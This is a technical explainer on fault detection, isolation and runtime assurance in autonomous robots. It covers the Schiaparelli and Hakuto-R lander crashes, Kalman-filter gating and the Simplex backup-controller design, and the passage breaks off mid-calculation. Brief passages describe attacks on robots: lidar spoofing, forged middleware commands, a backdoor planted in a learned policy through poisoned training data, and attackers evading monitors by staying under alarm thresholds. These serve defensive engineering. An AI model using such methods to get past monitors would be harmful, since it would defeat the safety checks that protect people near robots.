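# Detecting and containing faulty or compromised subsystems in autonomous robots

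## Faults, operating limits and the time available to react

An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, chooses its actions and moves without a person directing each motion. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery drones, lunar landers and humanoid factory machines. Each has many subsystems, often from different makers, and any of them can break, contain a design mistake or come under an attacker's control while the robot is moving. A rogue subsystem is one that behaves outside its permitted limits for any of these reasons. The term does not imply intent, so it covers a gyroscope with a cracked solder joint as well as a hijacked radio.

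Engineers have worked on the problem for decades under different names, including fault management in spaceflight and functional safety in cars and factories. Much of the shared vocabulary comes from computing. A joint committee of computer scientists began work on common definitions in 1980, and in 2004 Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues set out one scheme for both accidents and attacks in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. A fault is a defect in a part. It can cause an error, which is a wrong value inside the system that has not yet had an outward effect. A failure is the moment when the robot stops doing what it should. Many errors never lead to a failure, because another part overwrites the value or does not use it.

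### From sensor to motor

The documentation of PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, shows the usual arrangement. Sensors send readings to an estimator, which combines them into an estimate of the vehicle's state, such as its tilt and heading. A planner supplies a setpoint, which is the target state. A controller compares the setpoint with the estimate and adjusts its output to the actuators, usually motors, to bring the two together. The hardware of a typical PX4 drone includes a flight controller, satellite positioning, a compass, barometers, a camera or other payload and, on many models, a second "companion" computer for heavier work. Radios link the drone to the ground. In newer robots, a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and instructions into motions, does much of the planning. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes the chain as a closed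 loop, since every motion changes what the sensors measure next.

A fault in one component can reach the motors through the components that depend on its output. Avižienis and colleagues explain that a component has failed once an error appears in its output, and that this failure acts as an external fault on any component that receives the output. For example, if a drone's barometer reads ten metres too low, the estimator computes a low altitude and the controller commands more thrust from the motors. The drone then climbs and can hit whatever is above it, even though every component after the barometer has worked as designed.

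The barometer is at the start of the chain, but problems can also enter later. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of attacks. In the first, an attacker fires laser pulses into a lidar (a sensor that measures distance with light), the perception software reports an obstacle that does not exist, and the robot brakes hard. The second attack targets the middleware, the software that carries messages between the robot's programs. An unauthorised program joins the message network and publishes a false speed command, which goes to the actuators without passing through perception or planning. The third begins before the robot leaves the laboratory, when someone slips a poisoned example into the training data. The learned policy then behaves normally until a particular scene triggers the hidden behaviour, perhaps months later.

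The point where a fault or attack enters the system limits which checks can detect it. A monitor on the lidar doesn't receive speed commands, so it can't detect a forged one. A monitor next to the motors receives every command but has little information about whether a command makes sense. For example, it can't distinguish an emergency stop for a phantom obstacle from any other emergency stop.

### Random faults, design errors and attacks

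Avižienis and colleagues sort faults by eight criteria and arrive at 31 likely combinations. Three broad groups are enough for most robots. Random hardware faults come from causes such as wear, radiation and power surges. Design errors are human mistakes in the hardware, software or specification, and they may lie dormant for years until some input activates them. Attacks are faults that someone causes on purpose.

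The classic defence against random hardware faults is duplication, which depends on the duplicates failing independently. Suppose a sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a given hour. If two sensors fail independently, the chance of losing both is 1 in 100 million. But if one failure in every hundred has a cause that disables both sensors at once, that chance rises a hundredfold, to about 1 in a million. Adding a third sensor with the same weakness barely reduces it.

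A common-cause failure disables several supposedly independent parts together, or a part together with its monitor. The shared cause is often ordinary. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, a framework paper from July 2026, points to clocks, calibration procedures, processors, power supplies, training data and sensitivity to the same weather. A monitor that runs on the same processor as the controller it checks will freeze when that processor freezes. This is why Avižienis and colleagues treat fault tolerance as recursive, meaning that the mechanisms that protect the system also need protection.

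Design errors are almost by definition common-cause faults, because identical copies contain the same mistake and the same input triggers it in each. Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept identical channels for physical faults and for elusive software errors that disappear on a second attempt, but call for separately designed channels where the error is reproducible. Separate designs are expensive, and both design teams still work from one specification, which may itself be wrong.

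*Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) distinguishes natural faults, for which engineers set a tolerable range of uncertainty and design for the worst case within it, from attacks, which follow from an adversary's objectives, incentives and capabilities. An attacker who has found a way into one computer can use it on an identical second computer, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities does not give a meaningful probability of losing both. The attacker can also disable the monitor first, or keep a false reading just inside the alarm threshold, which random faults would do only by chance.

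When a robot detects a problem, though, it may be unable to tell whether the cause is an accidental fault or an attack. Feng and colleagues note that a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can produce the same perception failure. The first protective action can often be the same in both cases, but later steps should differ because an attacker may try to regain access, and a hacked computer may keep reporting that it is healthy.

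### Detection, isolation, containment and response

Handling a faulty or compromised subsystem takes four separate steps. Detection establishes that something is outside its limits. Fault isolation identifies the component responsible, but doesn't cut it off as the everyday meaning of "isolation" might suggest. Containment stops that component from affecting the rest of the robot, for instance by discarding a sensor's readings, blocking a computer's messages or cutting a motor's power. The response then brings the robot to a safe state.

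A satellite example in *Fault Management Metrics*, by Johnson, Ghoshal and colleagues, shows why detection and isolation are separate problems. A monitor measures how fast the satellite turns during a manoeuvre and raises an alarm if the rate is too low. The cause might be a thruster valve stuck shut, debris in a propellant line or an isolation valve that has closed by mistake. Engineers call these three candidates an ambiguity group. If all three are equally likely, a single guess will be right a third of the time. Yet the planned response, switching to the other set of thrusters, may work for any of them. Isolation needs to distinguish between causes only as finely as the choice of response requires, which keeps the work manageable on large systems. For NASA's Space Launch System rocket, for example, engineers reduced more than 16,000 failure modes to about 1,300 scenarios, and then to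 little over 100 cases for detailed analysis.

Robots that handle objects face the same ambiguity. Gao and colleagues imagine a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the motion may have come too late. Telling these causes apart takes evidence from different components, so a robot that records only the missed grasp can detect the problem but can't isolate its cause.

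A spacecraft can sometimes isolate a fault by trial. In another case from Johnson and colleagues, an actuator does not respond. The system switches to the spare actuator, then the spare electronics, waiting after each switch, and finally to the spare computer, which fixes the problem. This method works if the system has time for three attempts, but a robot arm next to a worker usually does not. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* holds that high-risk motion should not continue unchanged just because the diagnosis is uncertain. The robot may have to slow down, or hand over to a backup controller while that controller can still recover the situation, and look for the faulty component later.

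The safe state depends on the machine. Stopping immediately suits an arm bolted to the floor but may be wrong for a robot that is balancing or carrying a person. For automated vehicles, the corresponding term is "minimal risk condition", which means a stable, stopped state.

### False alarms and missed detections

A monitor needs a boundary between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The outputs, states and timings inside that boundary make up the subsystem's operating envelope. In practice the boundary is blurred. Gupta, Kurtz and colleagues (2018), in *Open Problems in Robotic Anomaly Detection*, describe a region of normal operation inside a larger region allowed by a safety factor, with risk growing beyond the larger region. Their example is a car engine running above its red line, which matters little for a moment but more the longer it continues. They also stress that an anomaly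 is not the same as a failure, because a robot may behave oddly quite often without ever failing.

Wherever the designer sets the threshold, the monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a real fault. Johnson and colleagues explain that a threshold closer to normal behaviour catches more failures but produces more false alarms. A missed fault leaves the robot as exposed as if it had no monitor. A false alarm makes the robot respond to a failure that does not exist, which can ruin a mission or waste a healthy spare, so adding a monitor always adds some new ways to fail. Gupta and colleagues add that operators who receive too many false alarms become overloaded and trust the robot less, and that the usual remedy, a higher alarm threshold, can suppress a true alarm that occurs only once. Where faults are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor may produce mostly false alarms.

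Waiting for confirmation can soften the trade-off. Suppose noise spoils one reading in a hundred at random. A monitor that takes ten readings a second and reacts to each bad one will raise a false alarm about every ten seconds. If it waits for three bad readings in a row, the average gap grows to about 28 hours. This calculation assumes that bad readings are independent, which they often are not. Gupta and colleagues mention a splash of water that covers a lidar for a few seconds. It would spoil dozens of consecutive readings and trip the monitor even though nothing had broken, although a robot with a blinded sensor should arguably slow down anyway.

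Confirming a fault also takes time. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) reports tests in which a robot safety computer detected a hung AI processor in about 2 milliseconds but took about 2,010 milliseconds to detect a sensor fault. Nearly all of the longer delay came from a two-second threshold that the designers set to filter out passing noise. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers three metres in that time. Whether such a delay is tolerable depends on what else protects the robot while the monitor waits.

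An attacker can exploit false alarms too. *GeoShield* (2025), a design for control systems spread over distant sites, has each region switch to a safe mode if expected messages do not arrive in time. An intruder who holds messages back could force that switch repeatedly without breaking anything. The design therefore aims to limit how many messages a single node can delay or drop in a given period.

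### What a monitor has to specify

The instruction "watch the controller for unusual behaviour" is too vague to use. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists what each monitored condition should specify, and the table applies that list to an imaginary warehouse robot. When a person steps into the robot's path, the planner requests a stop, but the faulty drive controller keeps commanding forward motion.

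| Item to specify | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption under check | The drive controller brakes whenever the planner requests a stop |
| Signal and update rate | The planner's request and the controller's command, 10 times a second |
| Threshold or decision rule | Three consecutive readings with forward drive during a stop request |
| Response and deadline | Disconnect the controller and apply a separate brake within 0.29 s of the fault |
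| Authority to confirm or resolve the event | The monitor may brake by itself; only a technician may reconnect the controller |

The deadline is the most important item to include, because without it no one can judge whether the update rate and the threshold are good enough. The last item, who has the authority to resolve the event, matters once the robot has stopped. If no one has that authority, the robot may restart with the fault still present. According to the framework paper, designers should also specify how the monitor itself behaves when it fails, for example through stale data, a wrong threshold or an interruption of service.

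Some assumptions rarely appear on such a list. Gupta and colleagues observe that anomaly detectors look for departures from normal behaviour but do not check whether the conditions that defined "normal" still hold. Their example is a robot built for flat floors that is operating on a slope. The warehouse robot's deadline depends on how well its brakes grip, which changes on a slope or a wet floor.

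### The reaction time budget

The robot keeps moving while all this goes on. Johnson and colleagues describe a race between the effects of a failure and the response to it, and they count the whole loop, from detection to the completed action, on the response's side. The reaction time budget is the longest time that may pass between a fault and the completed response if the robot is to avoid harm. A design stays within it when

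detection time + decision time + time to reach the safe state ≤ reaction time budget.

Car makers use the same inequality under other names. According to *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024), ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires the time to detect a fault plus the time to react to be less than the "fault tolerant time interval", which runs from the fault to the hazardous event. This interval is harder to determine than the detection and reaction times. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (2024) reports that the industry commonly records definitively when a fault occurs but relies on subjective judgement for when the hazardous event begins.

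The warehouse robot makes the arithmetic concrete. All the numbers are illustrative. The robot moves at 1.5 m/s, its brake slows it at 2 m/s², and the person is 1.0 m ahead when the fault takes effect. Disconnecting the controller and applying the brake takes 0.05 s. With speed *v*, deceleration *a* and a total delay *t* before braking starts, the robot travels

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

The second term, the braking distance, is 0.56 m and does not depend on the monitor. At 10 readings a second, three bad readings can take 0.3 s, which makes the delay 0.35 s and the total stopping distance about 1.09 m. The robot is then still moving at roughly 0.6 m/s when it reaches the person. At 50 readings a second, three bad readings take 0.06 s, so the delay falls to 0.11 s and the robot stops after about 0.73 m.

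The formula also gives the deadline in the table. Braking uses 0.56 m of the available metre, and the robot covers the remaining 0.44 m in 0.29 s. Braking itself lasts 0.75 s, so the full reaction time budget is about 1.04 s. The slower monitor misses the deadline by a small margin when the fault occurs at the worst moment, which is the case a designer has to plan for. It might well appear to pass a test, because if the fault occurs just before a reading, the third bad reading comes after only 0.2 s and the robot stops at 0.94 m.

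Lowering the robot's speed is an alternative to a faster monitor. At 1.0 m/s, the 10 Hz monitor is good enough because the robot stops after 0.60 m. At 2.0 m/s, no monitor can help because braking alone takes 1 m. A monitor also cannot help at 1.5 m/s on a wet floor that halves the deceleration, because the robot then needs over 1.1 m to stop even if detection is instantaneous. A faster monitor can also stop the robot unnecessarily. Three readings at 50 Hz cover so little time that a disturbance of 0.1 s can trigger a stop, whereas it would spoil only one or two readings at 10 Hz.

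*A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS2 Robot Architectures* (2026) proves a bound on detection delay for a monitor that checks whether the right programs are running and connected on a robot. The delay is at most the time the system's records take to settle after a change, plus the longest gap between samples, plus the time to report. The proof assumes that the monitor obtains complete information once the system has settled. Without that assumption, a missing component could go unreported indefinitely. The monitor's cycle is five seconds plus the time its queries take, which may be adequate for noticing a missing program but is far too slow to protect a person one metre away.

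Real delays also differ from specified ones. *Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested a vehicle's safety supervisor and counted any detection that took longer than 0.5 s as missed, which is sensible because a late alarm may protect nobody. Faults that grew gradually into a hazard took longer to detect, and in one scenario the vehicle came to rest 1.07 s after detection. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) labels every timing figure as specified, configured or measured, and its test plan matches the electrical signals against high-speed video of the robot coming to rest. This is partly meant to show what is still unknown about the delay inside the robot.

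All of these budgets allow for one fault at a time. *GeoShield* guarantees that the system will exclude the faulty parts or switch to safe mode within a set recovery time, but only if no further fault occurs during that time. If more faults occur during recovery, the guaranteed time becomes a multiple of the original. Random faults seldom occur so close together, but an attacker who controls several components can cause faults in them one after another, and the robot may not have time to recover from them all even if it could recover from one.

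## Schiaparelli and Hakuto-R: two landers that misjudged which sensor to believe

Fault isolation is hard when two sources of data disagree and each looks reasonable alone. Two uncrewed landers crashed after such a disagreement. Schiaparelli, a European Space Agency (ESA) test lander, hit Mars in October 2016, and Hakuto-R Mission 1, from the Japanese company ispace, hit the Moon in April 2023. In both cases, the sensor measuring distance to the ground was working properly and the software's own estimate was wrong.

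Both craft carried an inertial measurement unit, which measures rotation with gyroscopes and acceleration with accelerometers. Software adds up these measurements to estimate the craft's attitude (the direction it points), speed and position. This works without observing anything outside the craft, but the estimate drifts because every small error stays in the total. A radar or laser that measures the distance to the ground can correct the drift. But if that measurement and the inertial estimate disagree widely, the software needs a rule for which to use.

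### Schiaparelli's negative altitude

According to *ExoMars 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017), the report of an inquiry chaired by ESA's Inspector General, Schiaparelli's descent went to plan until its parachute opened at an altitude of 12 km (ESA, *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress*, 2016). The craft then swung faster than its gyroscopes could measure, and the inertial unit set a "saturation" flag. While the flag was on, the software assumed that the craft was turning steadily at the highest measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The flag stayed on for about a second, by which time the attitude estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, so the software calculated that the craft was hanging almost upside down.

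The engineers had believed the flag lasted 15 milliseconds. The error of 165 degrees built up in about a second, which implies an assumed rate of very roughly 165 degrees per second. At that rate, 15 milliseconds would have added only two or three degrees. The inquiry concluded that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted only 15 milliseconds. Nobody had measured the flag's duration when the supplier delivered the unit or tested its behaviour under saturation afterwards.

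The error did no harm until the radar came into use. A radar measures slant range, the distance along its beam, and the software converts this to altitude:

altitude = slant range × cos(angle between beam and vertical).

The cosine of 165 degrees is −0.97, so a correct slant range of 4 km becomes an altitude of about −3.9 km. A consistency check between the radar and the inertial estimate detected the mismatch and failed for more than five seconds. But the designers had treated a mismatch only as a sign of radar trouble, and because the craft could not land without radar, they had the software use it anyway after five seconds. The software therefore combined a correct range with a wrong angle, without checking the attitude estimate.

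Schiaparelli's estimated altitude was below ground, which satisfied the conditions for the last stage of landing. The craft released its parachute and fired its thrusters, which were set to stop when its total energy (from height and speed) fell below a threshold. On Mars, a height of −3.6 km contributes about −13 kilojoules per kilogram, while a descent at 100 m/s adds only 5. The thrusters therefore stopped as soon as the control logic allowed, after 3 seconds. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* gives the planned time as 30 seconds. The lander was still 3.7 km up, and it fell for 34 seconds before hitting the ground at about 150 m/s.

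### Physical limits and redundancy from a model

The simplest defence is a range check, which rejects any value outside the possible limits. A rate-of-change check rejects values that change impossibly fast. Tolker-Nielsen recommends both for altitude, which cannot be negative and cannot drop from 3.7 km to below zero in one second. Either check could have stopped the parachute release, but it would not have isolated the fault, since a negative altitude can come from a bad range measurement or a bad angle.

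Another check on the inquiry's list, that vertical acceleration during the final descent cannot exceed gravity, might have done so. Under a parachute at steady speed, the upward drag roughly cancels Mars's gravity of 3.7 m/s². Because its attitude estimate was upside down, the software would have added the drag to gravity and calculated a downward acceleration of about 7.3 m/s². That calculation doesn't use the radar, so the impossible result would have pointed to the attitude estimate as the error.

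Engineers call this kind of cross-check model-based (or analytical) redundancy. It uses a physical relationship between different sensors to check their readings, so neither sensor needs a duplicate. Schiaparelli's inertial unit sat away from the centre of gravity, so its accelerometers also picked up the craft's rotation. A point at distance *r* from the centre of a rotation *ω* (in radians per second) has an acceleration of *ω*²*r*. At 150 degrees per second and an illustrative distance of 0.3 m, that is about 2 m/s², which is easy to measure. The investigators calculated the rotation rate from the accelerometer readings and found that it matched the gyroscopes well, which helped them rule out a broken inertial unit.

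The radar provided similar evidence during the descent. It was receiving echoes from the surface, which would have been impossible if the craft had been upside down. The inquiry board believed that the software could have used the radar to work out the craft's tilt, and that a soft landing might still have been possible after the saturation.

Such checks inherit any errors in the model they use. ESA's simulations left out the way a parachute's area pulses at supersonic speed. In one simulated case the lander still rotated faster than 150 degrees per second, but the designers allowed too little margin above that rate. A more detailed simulation from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory later produced many cases beyond the gyroscopes' limit. An on-board check based on ESA's parachute model would have had the same error.

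### Hakuto-R at the crater rim

ispace's lander began its descent on 25 April 2023 from about 100 km. ispace (2023) later published a timeline. At around 15 km the laser rangefinder began to return readings, and the software used four of them to correct its altitude estimate. The two values were converging when the lander crossed the rim of a crater, a cliff about 3 km high. The measured altitude jumped to about 9 km while the estimate stood at about 6 km. The lander had not climbed. The ground had dropped away beneath it, which an inertial unit cannot sense.

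The software attributed the jump to a faulty rangefinder. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), it blocked the rangefinder's altitude data from then on. This safety feature worked as designed. SpaceNews reported that Ryo Ujiie, ispace's chief technology officer, told reporters the company had chosen it to make the lander more robust against a sensor failure.

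A radar velocimeter, which measures speed relative to the ground, should have started once the lander was below 2 km. It did not start when the estimated altitude passed that height, presumably because the real altitude was still over 4 km. This was one more clue that the estimate was wrong, but the descent continued. Five minutes after the rejection, the estimate reached zero while the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. The lander kept sinking at less than 1 m/s, and would have needed more than 80 minutes to reach the ground at that speed. About a minute later its fuel was running out, and it fell to the surface.

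The rule made more sense for the original landing site, a plain with few craters, where a sudden 3 km jump would probably have meant a broken rangefinder. ispace moved the target to Atlas crater after the critical design review of February 2021 and kept the same code, although such a jump was no longer good evidence of a fault. Mehta reports in *Moon Monday #129* that the company settled on the final site only a month before launch. ispace acknowledges that its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain along the new route.

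### The acceptance test

ispace has described its filter only in general terms, but the usual method is well known. The robot predicts what a sensor should report and subtracts the prediction from the actual reading. The difference is the residual, which ArduPilot's *EKF2 Estimation System*, part of the documentation for an open-source drone autopilot, calls an "innovation". A large residual shows that the reading and the prediction disagree. It does not show which of them is wrong.

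Most such systems use a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps an estimate together with a figure for its uncertainty. If the prediction has a standard deviation (typical error) of *σ*ₚ and the sensor has one of *σ*ₛ, the residual should have a spread of

*s* = √(*σ*ₚ² + *σ*ₛ²).

The acceptance test, also called a gate, accepts the reading only if the residual is at most *k* times *s*. With *k* = 3 and normally distributed noise, it rejects about one healthy reading in 370. This does little harm because the filter will almost certainly accept the next one.

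Suppose a lander's altitude prediction has a typical error of 100 m and its rangefinder one of 20 m. Then *s* is 102 m and the gate extends about 306 m on each side of the prediction. If a reading passes, the estimate moves towards it by a fraction *σ*ₚ²/*s*² of the residual, here 96 per cent. Without a gate, a false reading 3 km too high would shift the estimate by almost 2.9 km, which is why designers want one.

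Timing errors can also push a good reading outside the gate. *Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* describes how processing delays, for example with camera images, can make a filter reject accurate data. If a lander descends at 100 m/s and an accurate range reading arrives half a second late with the wrong timestamp, the residual grows by 50 m.

When a robot has many sensors, the pattern of residuals can help isolate the fault. A large residual for only one sensor suggests a problem with that sensor. According to ArduPilot's documentation, bad inertial data can make the residuals of all the sensors large, because the inertial unit produces the predictions. Hakuto-R had no other working source of altitude for this comparison.

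### How one rejection leads to the next

If the 3 km jump is real, the filter rejects a correct reading and keeps an estimate that is 3 km too low. A second later, the lander's true altitude and the estimate have both fallen slightly, so the next correct reading is still about 3 km higher than predicted, and the filter rejects it too. The test cannot end this cycle itself, because it excludes the only data that could correct the estimate.

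The gate widens with time because the filter becomes less certain without new readings. The filter's uncertainty estimate allows for drift in the inertial unit, but not for a sudden change in terrain height such as a cliff. If the typical error of the prediction grows by 1 m every second, the gate reaches about 1.2 km after five minutes and 3 km after about 15 minutes. Hakuto-R had five minutes between the rejection and an estimated altitude of zero. Over that time, the gap grew from about 3 km to about 5 km, while this gate would have widened by only 0.9 km.

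Statistics on the filter's health may not reveal the problem either. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) proves that residuals which pass a gate have a smaller spread than the theory for ungated readings predicts, even when every sensor is healthy. For a single quantity and a gate at two standard deviations, the spread shrinks by about 12 per cent. Engineers who look only at accepted readings will therefore think the filter is more accurate than it is. Rejected residuals need a separate record, because statistics on accepted readings omit any sensor that the filter has shut out.

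### Letting a sensor back in

Re-admission logic lets a system resume using a sensor it has rejected. ArduPilot's *EKF Failsafe* describes a simple version for drones. The filter ignores satellite positions that fall outside the gate, but if the mismatch lasts about seven seconds, it resets its own position and velocity to the satellite values. A brief disagreement is probably a sensor glitch, but a long one may mean that the filter's estimate has drifted.

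Schiaparelli's five-second rule worked similarly. If ispace had used it, the lander's altitude estimate would have been correct again within seconds of crossing the rim, with several minutes of fuel left. On Schiaparelli, the rule led to the crash because the error was in the attitude estimate, which the rule did not correct. Forcing the software to use a sensor again helps only if the software also corrects, or at least checks, the values it combines with the sensor's reading.

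A gentler option is to reduce a suspicious reading's weight. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for a camera-based system. The filter computes *γ*, which for a single quantity is the squared residual divided by *s*². If *γ* exceeds the level that 99 per cent of healthy readings should stay below, the filter multiplies the sensor's assumed variance (*σ*ₛ²) by *γ* divided by that level. In the lander example, the level is 6.63 and a 3 km residual gives a *γ* of about 865, so the variance rises about 130-fold. The reading then moves the estimate by about 480 m, and no single reading can move it by more than about 660 m.

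The table compares these rules in the lander example, with one reading per second and no growth in uncertainty between the down-weighted readings.

| Rule | One false reading, 3 km too high | Readings that stay 3 km higher |
|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | Estimate shifts by 2.9 km | Estimate follows almost at once |
| Reject outside the gate | No effect | Still rejected after five minutes |
| Reject, then reset after 7 s | No effect | Estimate follows after 7 s |
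| Reduce the weight | Estimate shifts by 480 m | About 470 m of the gap remains after ten readings |

The last column applies equally to a healthy rangefinder over a crater and to a broken one that has developed a constant 3 km error. In the second case, a rule that accepts the readings would carry the error into the altitude estimate. Telling the two cases apart takes more evidence, some of which is in the rejected readings themselves. If the lander is descending at 60 m/s and successive readings, one second apart, are 9,000, 8,940 and 8,880 m, the rangefinder is at least tracking the motion. A frozen sensor would repeat 9,000 m, and a noisy one would scatter. A map could then show whether the route crosses a 3 km cliff. The software could also run a second filter that starts from the rejected readings, and compare how well each filter predicts the other sensors' readings.

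A ground robot can often stop to run these tests, but a lander burns fuel throughout, so any time it spends on them leaves less time to react. NASA (2020) recommends that spacecraft operators be able to override the residual test, reset the filter's uncertainty without changing its estimate, and restart from a backup trajectory that no sensor reading has altered. These measures suit a long cruise better than a landing. On Mars, the radio delay alone rules out human help in the final minutes, so the software would have to take these steps itself.

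### Voting among sensors

With two identical sensors, a robot can detect a disagreement but cannot tell which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take the middle value. If three altimeters report 5.0, 5.1 and 8.9 km, the middle value is 5.1 km, whereas the average of 6.3 km matches none of them. The robot can then exclude the third altimeter if it disagrees with the other two for long enough.

Voting among three rangefinders would have helped Hakuto-R indirectly. All three would have measured the jump at the crater rim, and their agreement would have been strong evidence against a hardware fault. The software would still have needed a rule letting that evidence override its prediction.

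On Schiaparelli, extra inertial units of the same type would probably have helped little, because all of them would have exceeded their limit in the same swing and kept the flag on for too long, a common-cause failure. A unit with a wider measuring range, or a sensor that works on a different principle, would have been more useful. The project had given up its redundant electronics during development because money was short. Tolker-Nielsen accepts that the craft was not designed to survive a failed part, but argues that this did not excuse its inability to recover from anomalies, given the overlapping data on board.

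Range checks, voting and gates are designed to catch large disagreements, so they can miss a small, steady error. Some monitors therefore add up residuals over time, as the later section on spoofed drones explains.

### What ESA and ispace changed

The inquiry made 16 recommendations, partly for the next ExoMars mission. It called for software checks on attitude and altitude, and for backup modes that could attempt a landing with degraded data. It also asked the designers to consider ignoring the inertial unit while the parachute opens. It recommended worst-case analysis alongside random simulation, because even thousands of simulated landings can mislead if they all use the same inaccurate parachute model. Other recommendations dealt with suppliers, including testing key requirements before the project accepts a part. The inquiry also noted that nobody would probably ever have found the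 other weaknesses if the landing had succeeded.

After Mission 1, ispace planned to adjust the landing software, simulate a wider range of terrain, run more field tests of the velocimeter and settle the landing requirements earlier. Scientific American's *A Japanese Spacecraft Has Crash-Landed on the Moon—Again* later quoted Ujiie as saying that the company had modified the software for its second lander and carefully chosen the approach to the landing site. These steps address the cause directly, but ispace has not said in detail how the new filter determines when to use a rangefinder again after rejecting it.

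### ispace's second crash

ispace's second lander crashed in June 2025, again without a good altitude estimate. ispace (2025) found that the laser rangefinder had been late to produce valid measurements and that the landing software was not to blame. The rangefinder had either deteriorated in flight or never performed as well as the company expected. The first valid altitude came less than half a mile (about 800 m) above the surface, according to Sookdeo (2025), in *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder*. Payload's *ispace Blames Faulty Hardware for Failed Lunar Landing* reports that contact ended at 193 m with the lander moving at 42 m/s. To stop in that distance, it would have had to slow by about 4.6 m/s every second, nearly three times the pull of lunar gravity.

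Mission 2 posed a different isolation problem from Mission 1, because for most of the descent the lander had no reading to accept or reject. Company officials said that the software fixes from Mission 1 had worked, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025). That may be true, but the flight produced so few valid readings that it can hardly have tested how the revised filter would respond to another crater rim.

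The second crash does bear on redundancy. ispace's *External Review Task Force Report* (2026), by an outside panel, states that the fault-detection requirements covered the failure of one sensor of each type, but not of both rangefinders together. The second rangefinder was a poor backup against such a common-cause failure. The software had no alternative plan for poor rangefinder performance, although engineers had identified that risk and told management. A missing reading is also evidence, so a monitor could have raised an alarm when no valid range had arrived by a certain estimated height, while there was still time to brake early. The lander had roughly 4 per cent more propellant than the descent design assumed, which the panel thought future missions could use for a safer approach.

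The panel's first recommendation was terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander compares images of the ground with a map. The panel specified that the system must not depend on an existing altitude estimate, so that it provides a separate source of altitude. ispace plans to introduce the technique on its next lander model and to add an analysis of mission-critical failures to its design process. It will also favour sensor suppliers willing to explain how their products work.

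## Drones with a backup controller: the Simplex architecture

Even when a drone's sensors and state estimate are right, its controller can send a wrong command that makes it crash. Many of the best-performing controllers rely on machine learning or come from outside suppliers, and engineers often cannot prove that they will always behave safely. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such a controller anyway, by monitoring the drone in flight and switching to a simpler, trusted controller before the unverified one can cause a crash.

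The best-known design with a backup controller is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed from the 1990s onward. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while it was running. It has three parts. The advanced controller flies the drone in normal conditions and performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. The backup controller does something simple, such as braking to a hover. The decision module reads the drone's state at regular intervals and chooses which controller runs the motors.

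The decision module doesn't have to isolate the fault. It responds the same way whether a software bug, a poorly trained neural network or a hijacked planner is pushing the drone towards a wall.

The unverified controller can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student pilot who fainted in an F-16 fighter in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

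### The recoverable set

The recoverable set contains only the states from which the backup controller can still keep the robot safe. For a drone that brakes in a straight line with deceleration *b*, a state with speed *v* and distance *d* to the obstacle is recoverable if *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*). A drone flying towards a wall at 5 m/s with a deceleration of 5 m/s² needs 2.5 m to stop, so if it is 1 m away, it has not crashed yet but is already outside the recoverable set.

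Control must switch to the backup before the drone leaves this set, because the backup cannot guarantee recovery afterwards. A weaker backup makes the set smaller. If the backup could brake at only 2 m/s², the drone would need 6.25 m to stop, and the decision module would have to switch much earlier.

Real drones also tilt, rotate and drift in the wind, so their exact recoverable set is hard to calculate. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that an estimate that is too large is unsafe, while one that is too small makes the robot switch to a backup controller needlessly. Their design reduces needless switching by keeping several backup controllers and assembling a recoverable set for the current conditions. In tests on a wheeled robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds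 on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, under a tenth of the control period.

The software can also simulate the backup controller during flight. If the simulated drone avoids every obstacle and ends in a condition known to be safe, such as a hover in free space, the current state is recoverable. Hobbs and colleagues consider this easier for complicated machines, but note that longer predictions are more sensitive to noise.

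### When the drone has to switch

Suppose a drone is flying straight at an obstacle at *v* = 5 m/s (all numbers here are illustrative). The advanced controller can accelerate it at up to *a* = 4 m/s², the backup controller brakes at *b* = 5 m/s², and the decision module checks the drone's state every *T* = 0.1 s. At each check, the module must determine whether the advanced controller can safely stay in control until the next one, assuming the worst case of full acceleration towards the obstacle.

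In that case the drone covers *vT* + ½*aT*² = 0.52 m before the next check, and its speed rises to *v* + *aT* = 5.4 m/s. The backup then needs (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) = 2.92 m to stop. The module must therefore switch when the distance is less than

*d* = *vT* + ½*aT*² + (*v* + *aT*)²/(2*b*) ≈ 3.44 m.

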